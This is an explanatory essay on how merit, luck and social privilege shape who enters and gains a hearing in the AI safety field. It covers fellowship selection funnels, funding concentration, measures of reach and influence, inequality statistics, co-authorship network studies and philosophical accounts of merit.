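# Merit, luck and social privilege in who gets heard in AI safety, and how to measure them

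## How people enter AI safety and come to be heard

AI safety is the field of research and policy aimed at preventing advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, especially catastrophic harm. Technical researchers study how to make AI systems behave as people intend and how to detect when they do not. Governance specialists work on laws, standards and agreements among companies and states.

The field is young and small. 80,000 Hours' careers guide *AI safety fieldbuilding* estimates that a few dozen people worked full time on risks from advanced AI in 2017 and over a thousand by 2025. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates about 600 full-time staff in technical work and 500 in everything else. In a field of this size, a small number of gatekeepers, the people and organisations that decide who gets a place, a grant, a job or an audience, can determine many careers. A few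 researchers and writers end up with many readers, steady funding and calls from governments, and most do not. How much of that difference comes from the quality of their work, how much from chance, and how much from money, contacts and background?

### The routes to a hearing

A fellowship is a common way into AI safety. Fellows usually spend a few months doing research under an experienced mentor, often with a stipend. MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security) is among the largest programmes. Its summer 2026 programme had 120 fellows and 100 mentors, and connected fellows with groups such as Anthropic's Alignment Science team, the UK AI Security Institute and Redwood Research, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*. There are separate programmes for people who want to work on policy, including one run by GovAI. It has former fellows in the US, UK and EU governments, at the leading AI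 companies and in think tanks, according to GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track*.

*How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* roughly ranks fellowships by how ready an applicant needs to be. It places part-time and first-project schemes such as SPAR and AI Safety Camp one level below MATS, Astra and the Anthropic Fellows programme, though the ranking is admittedly impressionistic. 80,000 Hours reports an estimate, from two organisations that run such programmes, of about 2,000 research fellows in 2026, more than three times the whole field's technical staff a year earlier. Some people hold two fellowships in a year and the field is growing, but many fellows must still go through another selection process when their programme ends.

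People usually enter AI safety by getting a job at an AI company, a government body such as the UK AI Security Institute or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a university, or a nonprofit research group. Some openings draw hundreds of applicants, but according to 80,000 Hours, the few who have what employers want tend to receive several offers at once.

Other routes have no formal admissions process. Anyone can post on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the field's informal debate takes place and readers' votes affect what others see. Researchers publish papers at machine-learning conferences such as NeurIPS and meet at invitation-only workshops. Podcasts, newsletters and the press carry a few people's views well beyond the field, and the Tarbell Fellowship pays journalists to learn to cover AI.

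Success in one of these routes can help in another. MATS advises applicants to publish blog posts, gain research experience in other programmes, and build up strong references. A forum post can therefore help someone win a fellowship, and their mentor there may later provide a reference for a grant.

### Who pays

Outside companies and governments, philanthropy funds most of this. The table uses figures from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November 2026. Manifund is itself a small funder and runs a platform where people post proposals publicly.

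| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Way in for an applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B | Some open calls; mostly finds grantees itself |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | None for AI safety |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | Occasional calls, none open |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | Email; most proposals get no reply |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100M | No unsolicited requests |
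| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | Open application |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | Open application |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15M | $40M | No open application |
| Five smaller funders together | about $17M | $53M | Four of the five take applications |

Coefficient Giving, known until recently as Open Philanthropy, gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It accounts for about 72% of the 2025 total and about 54% of the total expected for 2026. Both shares are rough, because many entries are best guesses and some money is counted twice, as when Coefficient gives to the training organisation BlueDot Impact and BlueDot makes grants of its own. The apparent fall in concentration also partly reflects $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which by November had published no list of its AI grants. Without that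 money, Coefficient's share for 2026 would be 62%. The funders also share donors. Moskovitz provided $29 million of the $63 million in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, provided the rest.

Funders that take general applications (see the last column) expect to give about $142 million in 2026, roughly 8% of the total. People unknown to the funders can apply for more than this, because Coefficient also runs open calls for particular kinds of work. Even so, most of the money goes to people a grantmaker already knows or seeks out.

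Large grants can also depend on very few people. In Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of its AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking explains that a typical grant now needs active approval from one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Coefficient approved an initial $10 million for a new institute 12 days after the first conversation. Jacob Tsimerman, who is setting up the institute, is a mathematician with a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. BlueDot makes much smaller grants, averaging about $7,200. By November 2026 it had made 1,276 of them, for $9.15 million in all.

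Jack Lewars (2026), in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, argues that funding concentration should be judged by how far grantees depend on one funder, however many funders there are. If their main funder withdraws, often no one else can replace it. Lewars recalls strategy meetings in which organisations asked "what will Coefficient Giving think of that?" He declares a conflict of interest, since he advises donors and runs his own fund, and he takes two objections seriously. New foundations might hire the same people with the same views, and the more funders can act alone, the more likely it is that one of them will back a harmful project. In response, he proposes a handful of large funders who share information with each other.

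A small early grant can matter a great deal. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) gives the example of Timaeus, a research group that started in August 2023 with $143,000 from four people authorised to give away Manifund's money. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, an alignment research organisation that received $160 million from Coefficient, the funder's largest AI safety grant so far. Manifund chose this example for a fundraising appeal, and it does not mention the groups that got a first grant and achieved little. No one knows what happened to the groups that asked for the same amount that summer and did not get it.

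### One gate in numbers

The summer 2026 round of MATS is a rare case where outsiders can follow applicants through each step. About 2,200 people applied for about 120 places, and selection had three stages.

In stage 1, applicants described their background, experience and motivation, and chose one or more research tracks, such as empirical work, theory or policy. A large language model then screened out applicants who clearly fell below a minimum standard.

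Stage 2 rested on a score. A language model graded each applicant's materials against written criteria, and in the empirical track, by far the biggest, the grades went into a weighted average:

score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Technical execution was weighted 50% machine-learning engineering, 30% software engineering and 20% mathematics. Before averaging the grades, MATS multiplied the research grade by 1.0 if the applicant's experience directly matched the research on offer, by 0.85 if it was adjacent and by 0.60 if it was distant. An applicant graded 8 out of 10 on everything (a scale invented for this example) would average 8.0 with directly relevant experience and 6.4 with distant experience. So among equally skilled researchers, the rule favored those who had already found a way to do this kind of research.

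High scorers went on to stage 3, and three special pathways let in some people who scored below the cutoff. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* examines these pathways. In stage 3, applicants chose "streams", each consisting of one or more mentors with a shared research agenda. The mentors reviewed their own applicants, tested or interviewed some, and ranked those they wanted. Those ranked high got offers, and the others went on a waiting list.

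| Step | People | Share of previous step | Share of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | | 100% |
| Passed stage 1 | 1,991 | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Reached stage 3, review by mentors | 804 | 40.4% | 36.5% |
| Got a work test, an interview or a ranking | 519 | 64.6% | 23.6% |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | 36.4% | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 66.7% | 5.7% |

The first screen eliminated 212 applicants and stage 2 eliminated 1,187, the most of any stage. Nearly two thirds of applicants, 1,399 in all, were therefore out before any mentor reviewed them. Selection among the remaining 804 depended on the judgement of particular mentors, and fewer than one in four made it onto a list.

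These numbers come from MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, one of 31 linked analyses of the fellowship's records. The overview page, MATS (2026), is dated 10 May 2026 and has no named author, and the whole set is hosted outside MATS's own web domain. The analyses are attributed to MATS here because they use application files that only the fellowship would hold. MATS's own website lists the same number of places and an acceptance rate of about 4–7%, which is broadly consistent with these numbers.

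Some of the prose in these analyses contradicts the tables. The text gives the number of people reaching stage 3 as about 600 and the share of them who were ranked as about 30%, but the table shows 804 people and its figures work out to 23.5%. The 600 may come from the empirical track, which had 638 of the 804. In MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, the text describes a growing share of applicants whose highest degree is a bachelor's, but the table shows a fall from 44% to 35% over five cohorts. The tables are safer to rely on because they come straight from the records, though they aren't flawless, since the education shares for the latest cohort add up to only 75%.

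Odds like these are normal in the field. Pivotal, which runs a nine-week fellowship in London, puts acceptance at comparable programmes at 1–5% and its own at about 3%. In 2026, a million-dollar grant round run by grantmaking.ai, a Manifund project, funded 33 of 581 applications, also 5.7%.

Applying also takes a lot of time. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025), an applicant who kept a diary, reports spending 17.5 hours on the Astra fellowship application alone, including a seven-hour work test and a five-hour research assessment. That application succeeded, but at acceptance rates of a few per cent, most people will have to put in similar hours several times, and those with full-time jobs or small children have less time to do so.

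### Three offers and a rejection

Suppose four equally able people apply in a round like this one. Ruth had savings, so she left her job and spent eight months on an AI safety project. That experience counts as directly relevant and puts her score above the cutoff. Tomas had not done a project like that, but a university friend who works at an AI laboratory told him which stream needed someone like him and read his answers before he sent them. Leila had neither advantage, but her borderline application happened to go to a mentor who marks generously. All three get offers. Daniel has no savings, no friend in the field and a strict reader, and he is rejected.

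Leila's offer is a matter of luck, a difference in outcome due neither to merit nor to social position. Tomas benefits from social privilege, an unearned advantage that comes from family, wealth, nationality, schooling or membership of a group. Ruth's offer is harder to classify. If her parents gave her the savings, her offer also goes back to privilege, but by the time a mentor reads her application, her work really is better than Daniel's. "Merit" can mean the quality of a person's work or the contribution they can be expected to make, and a mentor who prefers Ruth may be right in both senses. The list of offers doesn't show these differences, only that Leila, Tomas and Ruth received offers and Daniel did not.

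### Reading the evidence

Telling such cases apart in real data requires some statistics. A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two things move together. At 1, they rise together exactly along a straight line, and at −1, one falls exactly along a straight line as the other rises. At 0, a straight line doesn't help predict one from the other.

The share of variance explained, written R², measures how much of the spread in an outcome one can predict from other information. With a single predictor, it is the square of the correlation, so a correlation of 0.5 explains only a quarter of the spread. When MATS used application data to predict how mentors would later rate fellows, R² in one cohort was 0.26. The other 74% includes luck, but also abilities that the application form missed, events during the fellowship, and the mentors' own inconsistency.

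Any figure from a limited number of people is uncertain, and a confidence interval gives a range of plausible values for it. If researchers repeated a study many times, about 95% of the 95% intervals they computed would contain the true value. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* reports a correlation of 0.046 between the stage 2 score and performance on a take-home test among 87 people, with an interval from −0.174 to 0.263. The score might be unrelated to test performance, or modestly related in either direction. All 87 had already come through earlier screening, which tends to shrink a correlation. The interval comes from drawing 2,000 random samples from the same data and measuring how much the correlation varied across them.

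Confounding is the harder problem, because more data won't remove it. It occurs when a third factor affects two things and makes one look like the cause of the other. MATS reports that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 now work in the field, and Constellation reports over 80% for the first cohort of its Astra fellowship. The fellowships may have led to these careers, but both programmes select people who already show skill and commitment, many of whom might have found such jobs anyway. Contacts or savings that helped them get the fellowship could also have helped them get the job. It would be fairer to compare fellows with people who narrowly missed a place, such as those whom mentors ranked but who never got off the waiting list, than with the general public, though selection from a waiting list isn't random either.

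## Reach and influence: what they are and how unequally they are spread

A fellowship or job brings someone into AI safety but doesn't guarantee that others will listen to them. Being heard can mean having reach or having influence. Reach is how many people, and which people, encounter someone's work or views. Influence is how much someone changes what others believe, fund, research or decide. Reach is easier to measure, so people often use it as a proxy for influence, though it is sometimes a poor one.

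### Being seen, believed and acted on

A video about AI risk could get two million views and still have almost no influence, if most viewers already agreed with it and none of them voted, donated or worked any differently afterwards. A memo read only by the five officials drafting a rule on AI could have much more. If it convinced three of them to remove an exemption, every AI company in the country would have to test its models before release. Reach therefore has to include who is listening as well as how many.

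Influence is the difference between what happened and what would have happened otherwise. If the officials had already decided to remove the exemption, the memo changed nothing, even if they quote it when they announce the rule. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the memo, so any figure for influence is partly a guess.

People can also change their beliefs without changing what they do, or the reverse. Someone may finish an essay convinced that AI companies should slow down, and then do nothing about it. A company may copy a rival's safety practice without accepting the argument for it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes one way this can happen. When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Dario Amodei, its chief executive, asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few do, he writes, those companies become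 much more interested in the practice. They don't have to agree with Anthropic, since losing recruits is reason enough. Amodei is describing his own strategy, so his account calls for some caution.

Some jobs also compel attention. When the head of a leading AI company publishes an essay, rivals, reporters and legislators have to read it, however good or bad it is, because it may reveal what the company will do next. The head can also act on the essay's proposals without persuading anyone outside the company.

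### One signature and one essay

Amodei signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter in July 2026 and published an essay on the same theme in September. Comparing the two gives a rough idea of what a post adds. The letter's signers, all employees of frontier AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. One copy of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) has 1,171 signatures. Without any one of them, 1,170 people would still be asking for the same thing, so a typical signer had almost no individual influence, even if the letter as a whole mattered.

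Some signatures drew more attention than others. The website displays 20 names first, 14 of them with senior titles such as chief scientist or co-founder. *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks* (2026), a Reuters report in The Business Times, names only three signers: Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist and a vice-president at Meta. A signature is also not strong evidence of belief. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* (2026) reports that Danny Sawyer of Google signed because he preferred a planned approach to a panicked one, although he called deliberate pacing extremely difficult and potentially more harmful than helpful.

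In his essay, published on 12 September, Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with access like an employee's, that democratic governments and industry govern the pace of AI together, and that the United States seek coordination with China. The same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match the commitment on evaluators, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*. Two members of Congress also answered Amodei by name, according to The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026). Ted Lieu thanked him and asked whether he would certify that Anthropic could turn its models off. Ro Khanna called for a ban on self-improving AI and for criminal penalties, neither of which Amodei had proposed.

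Within seven weeks, the same person put his name to two similar messages, and the essay got him personal replies from a rival chief executive and from Congress. The comparison is imperfect because the essay was longer and included a promise that Anthropic could keep on its own.

Anthropic began working with embedded evaluators, which Amodei could simply decide to do as chief executive, but the pilot OpenAI announced in November appeared much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Amodei's follow-up essay that month was coolly received outside Anthropic, as Terry (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, sees the power behind these essays as the problem. He wants readers to take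 Amodei's writing just seriously enough to stop entrusting him with so much power, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow.

A junior employee can sometimes reach far more people than most executives. Jacob Coxon had worked at Anthropic for four months when he resigned over safety concerns in September 2026. His X post about resigning drew more than 115 million views, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (2026). In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (2026), the AI commentator Alberto says he thinks the resignation brought safety concerns into the mainstream and made people more receptive to Amodei's essay a few days later. If Alberto is right, Coxon deserves some of the credit for the response to Amodei, but counting replies to the essay would not show his contribution.

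### Common measures and their gaps

| Measure | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | Papers that refer to someone's work | Memos and private advice; whether the citing author agreed with the work or even read it |
| Forum karma | Readers' votes on posts and comments | Readers who don't vote, and everyone outside the forum |
| Viewer minutes | Time people spend watching | Who watched, and what they believed or did afterwards |
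| Network position | Where someone sits in a web of collaborators | Collaboration without a joint paper; whether ideas pass along the links |
| Grants controlled | Money someone can award | Advice to grantmakers; whether another funder would have paid |

Viewer minutes measure how much people watch someone's work. Karma reflects both attention and approval, because people have to find a post before they can vote on it. On LessWrong, users with high karma can also cast heavier votes, so the score partly reflects the opinions of people who were already popular there. Citations come closer to measuring whether work is acted on, at least within research. They are a poor measure of influence for governance specialists, whose most important readers may be officials who never publish a paper.

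The amount of grant money a person controls measures the influence that comes with their job. A grantmaker who can approve $10 million may have no public readership and still determine which research groups exist next year. But the budget overstates their influence if other funders would have supported the same groups.

### What a dollar buys on YouTube

Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, tried to turn a measure of reach into something closer to influence. Austin Chen works at Manifund, and Marcus Abramovitch is one of the people authorised to give away its money. Abramovitch collected the number of views and the length of each video from YouTube. He assumed that people watched 33% of a video on average, unless a creator sent him better data. He then calculated:

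quality-adjusted viewer minutes = views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

Qa is the value of the audience, with 1 for a random person in the world and higher numbers for people with more power, money or relevant talent. Qf is how well the video conveys an important message, compared with an average video by Robert Miles, a long-standing AI safety YouTuber. Qm runs from −1 to 1 and depends on how closely the message matches what the rater wants viewers to hear. Abramovitch divided the result by the cost of the videos, counting the creators' unpaid time and subtracting revenue.

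Good channels produced roughly 150–300 adjusted minutes per dollar. Abramovitch estimates that paying YouTube to promote existing videos buys about 8 minutes per dollar. This twenty- to forty-fold gap overstates the channels' advantage, because only their figure includes the quality weights. Before any weighting, Miles's videos produced about 32 minutes per dollar (31.6 million minutes for an estimated $1 million), four times the figure for promotion.

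Abramovitch then gave Miles's audience a weight of 12, against 4 for the animated channel Rational Animations. He had asked about 50 people to name AI safety YouTubers, and all of them mentioned Miles first, which surprised him because Miles's view counts are not exceptional. Three people told him they worked in AI safety because of Miles's videos. These answers are better evidence of influence than view counts, but they come from people with some connection to AI safety, so they don't show how many of each channel's viewers took no further interest. One creator whose channels Abramovitch had rated also objected that people think of Miles first mainly because he was the earliest.

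The same creator disputed much of the data in comments on another version of the study, *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"* (2025). Abramovitch had rated the creator's short videos at 18 adjusted minutes per dollar, while the creator calculated 389. They disagreed about both viewing figures and costs. The creator counted $8,000 for four weeks of funded work, while Abramovitch counted $26,000 for 13 weeks at the same rate, because unpaid work takes time too. Combining the creator's viewing figures with Abramovitch's costs would give about 120 adjusted minutes per dollar. The creator also pointed out that the 17 million views credited to one podcast were for its whole channel, and that the podcast itself had about 1 million.

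They also disagreed about advertising. Some podcasters pay to promote their episodes, and the creator argued that viewers who arrive this way often don't engage. Abramovitch replied that the costs already include advertising. That is a fair answer for a donor comparing channels, but it doesn't show whether a podcast has a large audience because it is good or because its host could afford to advertise.

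### An appeal that went further with money

A LinkedIn post from May 2026 had the same mixture of earned and bought reach. A former Google employee who does community organising in San Francisco wrote the post, a "Plea to the Laid-off", for technology workers who might move into AI safety. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, gave a small grant to advertise it for 12 days. By 2 June it had 118,000 impressions, according to *Learnings from a 'viral' Linkedin post* (2026). An impression is one appearance on a screen, so one person can account for several without reading the post. The guide attached to the post had about 2,200 views, less than 2% of the impressions.

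Twenty-seven people booked calls, all within 24 hours, and the organiser took the booking calendar down after the first day. The impressions built up over 12 days, and for most of that time nobody could book, so the ratio of about 4,400 impressions per call doesn't show how many impressions it took to produce a call. The organiser also doesn't separate paid impressions from unpaid ones, so the share of the reach that BlueDot's money bought is unknown.

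About 11 of the calls had taken place when the organiser wrote up the results. The organiser had expected callers who were already convinced, but many needed an introduction to AI safety. Five seemed worth following up, two of them with monthly coaching. By July, at least five people had applied to BlueDot and mentioned the post, and a mid-career programme lead had won a place on a security residency. These are changes in what people did, though some of them might have taken these steps without the post. The organiser thought a few such cases made the project worthwhile, and the number of impressions would have been a poor predictor of how many there would be.

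### Top share and the Gini coefficient

Two simple measures describe how unequally a group shares something such as readers, citations or grant money. The top share is the fraction of the total that belongs to the highest-ranking people, such as the top 1% or 10%. The Gini coefficient compares every person with every other. It is 0 when everyone has the same amount, and it approaches 1 when one person in a large group has everything:

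G = (sum of the differences between all pairs of people) ÷ (number of people² × average)

Suppose five writers have 100, 100, 200, 600 and 4,000 readers. The total is 5,000 and the average is 1,000. The most popular writer, who is the top 20% of the group, has 80% of the readers. For the Gini coefficient (G), the differences between the most popular writer and the other four are 3,900, 3,900, 3,800 and 3,400, which add up to 15,000. The differences between the other six pairs add up to 1,600. So G = 16,600 ÷ (25 × 1,000) = 0.664. The maximum for five people is 0.8, so it is risky to compare very small groups with large ones.

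If the four less popular writers had 250 readers each, the Gini coefficient would fall to 0.6, but the top share would still be 80% because it doesn't depend on how the remaining readers are divided.

Both measures also depend on who is in the group. If we add five people who wrote something but found no readers, the Gini coefficient rises from 0.664 to 0.832, and the top 20%, now two people, has 92% of the readers. Data on AI safety usually leave such people out, because people who were never published, funded or hired leave few records. Measured inequality in who gets heard is therefore probably too low.

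### The people between AI safety and AI ethics

In a co-authorship network, a link joins any two people who have written a paper together. *Women, artificial intelligence, and key positions in collaboration networks* (Hajibabaei, Schiffauerova and Ebadi, 2022) measured network position in three ways for 115,717 people who wrote AI papers from 2000 to 2019. Degree centrality is based on how many different co-authors someone has. Closeness centrality is higher when someone can reach the rest of the network in fewer steps. Betweenness centrality is higher when someone lies on more of the shortest paths between other people.

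A researcher can have few co-authors but high betweenness. Suppose there are two groups of three researchers, and everyone has written with everyone else in their own group. A seventh researcher, Noor, has written with one member of each group. She has two co-authors, while each of them has three, but all nine shortest paths from one group to the other run through her. Hajibabaei and colleagues call people with high betweenness "gatekeepers", though someone like Noor may have no jobs or grants to give. They also assumed, without testing it, that central researchers have more impact.

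Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used such a network to study the divide between AI safety and AI ethics, the field concerned with harms such as bias, discrimination and surveillance. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conference venues between 2020 and 2025, searched them for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, and then used a language model to remove papers that were about something else. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. By keyword, 2,874 papers were purely about safety, 2,959 purely about ethics and 609 mixed.

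The author network covers the 4,564 people with at least two of these papers. Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of collaborations were between authors of the same category. They also ranked authors by their number of co-authors and looked at the shortest paths between safety authors and ethics authors. The top 1%, about 46 people, lay on 58.0% of those paths. One path can run through several people, so the other 99% of authors may lie on many of the same paths, and the 58.0% can't be read the way a share of readers can.

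To judge whether 58% is high, Roytburg and Miller built two null models, randomised versions of the data that indicate what to expect if some feature of the real network didn't matter. In one, they kept every link but shuffled the safety and ethics labels among the authors. In the other, they kept each author's number of co-authors but randomised who had written with whom. They ran each model 1,000 times. They also removed the authors with the most co-authors and repeated the measurements.

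| Share of safety–ethics paths | Real network | Shuffled labels | Randomised links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1%, nobody removed | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| Top 5%, nobody removed | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| Top 1%, 50 authors removed | 13.2% | 14.1% | 3.6% |
| Top 1%, 100 authors removed | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Top 5%, 100 authors removed | 81.8% | 77.5% | 44.2% |

The 58.0% is higher than either model would readily produce by chance, but most of it is not specific to safety and ethics. With shuffled labels, the same people still lie on 52.9% of the paths between two arbitrary groups, because they are central to the whole network. The divide between the fields adds about five percentage points. Even with random links, the top 1% lie on 38.3% of paths because they have so many co-authors.

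Removing the 100 best-connected authors would make the fields somewhat more separate, but other well-connected authors would still link them. After the removal, the top 5% still lay on 81.8% of paths, and the proportion of collaborations within a category rose only from 83.1% to 85.8%. Roytburg and Miller interpret the top 1%'s drop to 0.0% as a sign that contact between the fields is extremely fragile, but that conclusion doesn't follow. The top 1% is only about 46 people, so removing 100 authors probably removes all of them, and the figure is zero in both null models too. (The 13.2% that remains after 50 removals suggests that the ranking used for removal doesn't exactly match the one that defines the top 1%.)

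The share of author pairs who can reach each other within five steps is better evidence of a divide. It was 16.9% for pairs of one safety author and one ethics author, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled. But it was only 15.0% for pairs of ethics authors, so part of the pattern is that ethics researchers are poorly connected in general.

The study also covers only part of the AI safety field. Roytburg and Miller left out preprints, and the conferences don't include forum posts or most reports from companies, where many AI safety researchers publish. Their safety keywords range from power-seeking AI to jailbreaking and explainability, so the best-connected authors may be academics with large research groups who rarely deal with the field's fellowships and funders. A chain of joint papers shows who worked together, but it doesn't prove that an idea spread along the chain.

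### Why inequality doesn't reveal its cause

Among the five writers, the top share of 80% and the Gini coefficient of 0.664 don't depend on which writer has which audience. Both would be the same whether the 4,000 readers belonged to the best writer, one picked at random, or a relative of the editor.

Merit, luck and favour could each easily produce large gaps in readership. Suppose that readership depends on five abilities, such as choosing a good question and writing clearly, and that their effects multiply. Someone about 2.1 times as good as a colleague at each of them would have about 40 times as many readers, or 4,000 to the colleague's 100. Now suppose that 64 equally good writers start with the same number of readers and each toss a coin six times, doubling their readership with every head. On average, one of them gets six heads and ends up with 64 times as many readers as someone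 who gets none. Real reputations can grow more unevenly than this, because early success often makes later success more likely. Favour can create a gap more simply, as when an editor puts a friend on the front page every week.

A 40-fold gap in reach is not necessarily unfair, even if the writers' work differs only slightly in quality, because readers have limited time. If everyone reads one newsletter a week and can tell which is best, a writer who is 1% better than the rest could end up with nearly all the readers. That may be a bad way to spread attention, since the field would probably learn more if people read more widely, but the order of the writers would still reflect the quality of their work.

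Equal reach wouldn't prove fairness either. If a forum assigned every writer 1,000 readers, the Gini coefficient of reach would be 0, even though careless work would get as many readers as careful work. To tell a fair distribution from an unfair one, we need to know how good each writer's work is, what advantages each started with, and whether the same writer would come out on top if they all began again.

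## Merit: what it means and how well selectors can see it

"Merit" can mean the quality of someone's work or their expected contribution, and people sometimes also use it to mean desert, what someone ought to receive as a matter of justice. A professor close to retirement may have the best record of anyone applying for a five-year grant, while a student with one rough paper would do more with the money. A prize for past work should go to the professor and the grant to the student, but these choices don't show which of them deserves more.

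Merit also depends on what the selector wants to achieve. The economist Amartya Sen argues in *Mérite et justice* (2007), the French translation of his chapter "Merit and Justice", that what we count as merit follows from our idea of a good society and how we judge its successes and failures. He contrasts rewarding people to encourage actions that have good results with rewarding them because an action was right or well done, whatever came of it. Suppose a researcher spends a year carefully testing a promising way to detect deception in AI systems and finds that it doesn't work. On the second view, the year deserves full credit, while on the first it matters whether the result saved anyone else from trying the same thing.

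Mentors at the same fellowship can want different things too. MATS found that mentors in interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, weighted mathematics and research skills heavily. Mentors working on control and oversight of AI systems cared more about software engineering and soft skills. In streams that test what AI models are capable of, applicants with better soft skills were slightly less likely to be selected, other things being equal. An applicant can therefore have a lot of merit for one mentor and little for another, and any single ranking of all 2,203 applicants has to average over those differences.

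If merit means expected contribution, other people's prejudice can lower a person's merit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meritocracy* (2023) describes two applicants for a factory job. Daryl is more skilled and careful than John and so has more merit, but would produce less than John because the factory is full of racists. Similarly, if officials take a policy researcher less seriously because of her accent, she will have less influence on them. A funder who looks only at expected contribution will pass on the officials' prejudice without sharing it. The funder could instead ask what she would contribute if people judged her work fairly, but might then get less for the money.

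### Two years of study, paid for by parents

Suppose Clara's parents paid her rent for two years while she taught herself machine learning and reproduced the results of published safety papers. She put in about 4,000 hours. Omar, who is just as talented and determined, had a warehouse job and managed 800 hours in the same two years. They apply for the same fellowship, and Clara's portfolio is clearly better.

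If merit means the quality of past work, Clara has more of it, no matter who paid the rent. If it means expected contribution, the answer depends on how far ahead the selector looks. Clara will almost certainly do more in a three-month project. Over five years, Omar could catch up if the fellowship gives him the time he lacked. His progress on eight hours a week is evidence that he learns fast, but not proof, because the first few hundred hours of study usually teach more than the next few hundred.

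Whether Clara deserves her place is harder to judge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who is the best applicant because of hard work has a strong case for deserving the job, but "things are murkier" if the reason is a rich family. Clara fits both descriptions, because her family's money gave her the time and she did the work. One view compares her to a runner with a head start, who can win the race without deserving the medal. On a libertarian view, she is entitled to the place as long as everyone entered freely and knew the rules. Anyone who wants to discount Clara's two years also has to decide whether to discount a gift for mathematics, since nobody earns that either. Philosophers disagree about whether advantages of birth and advantages of talent differ morally.

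A fellowship meant to reduce risks from AI can admit Clara for what she will contribute without claiming that she deserves the place more than Omar. It still has a reason to care about him, because if people can only show their ability after two years of unpaid study, the field loses everyone who would have been just as good but couldn't afford it. Paying for such study would recover some of them, while marking Clara down would not make Omar more skilled.

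### How much people differ

Selecting well matters more if people differ a lot in performance. *How much does performance differ between people?*, by Max Daniel and Benjamin Todd, reviews research on this question for effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Daniel and Todd were interested in heavy-tailed distributions, in which a few people account for a large share of the total.

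| What is measured | Share belonging to the top 1% |
|---|---|
| Output in moderately complex jobs, such as cook | 3.7% |
| Papers by scientists with long careers | 4.0% |
| Citations of scientists with long careers | about 7% |
| World income, 2005 | 21% |
| Market value of companies funded by Y Combinator, a start-up investor | over 80% |

The figures for cooks and scientists come from curves fitted to data. Scientists, measured by number of papers, are barely more unequal than cooks, although only the scientists' distribution counts as heavy-tailed. So whether a distribution is heavy-tailed is a poor guide to how much a selector could gain by finding the best people.

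Even if several abilities multiply each other's effects, output could be spread almost evenly or concentrated in a few people. Multiplying many independent factors tends to produce a log-normal distribution, in which the top 1%'s share of output depends on how much people differ. If someone who does better than 84% of colleagues produces 1.1 times as much as the median colleague, the top 1% produce only 1.3% of the total. If that person produces 2.7 times as much as the median, the top 1% produce 9%, and at 7.4 times, they produce 37%.

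Daniel and Todd count citations and sales as performance even when they partly reflect things outside a person's control. Among successful authors, the top 1% stay on the New York Times bestseller list over 25 times as long as the median. One commenter on Daniel and Todd's forum post guessed that these top authors are only a little more talented and have slightly better marketing teams. Another pointed out that the second-best scientist's work may be nearly as useful as the best scientist's, even if the best gets 1,000 times more citations. That citation gap alone doesn't justify a funder paying 1,000 times more for the best scientist.

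### Knowing beforehand

Even if contributions are very unequal, a selector may be unable to tell in advance who will make the large ones. Suppose a programme has 100 applicants. One will produce work worth 1,000 and the others will each produce work worth 10, so the top 1% will account for about half of the total value of 1,990. If nobody can tell the applicants apart, each has an expected value of 19.9, and a lottery is as good as any other selection method.

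Now suppose a test reliably identifies a group of ten that includes the future star. Each of the ten has an expected value of 109, compared with 10 for everyone else. Selecting from that group is worth a great deal, even though nobody knows which of the ten will succeed. The case for careful selection depends on how unequal the predictions are, which is why Daniel and Todd distinguish predicted performance from performance measured afterwards.

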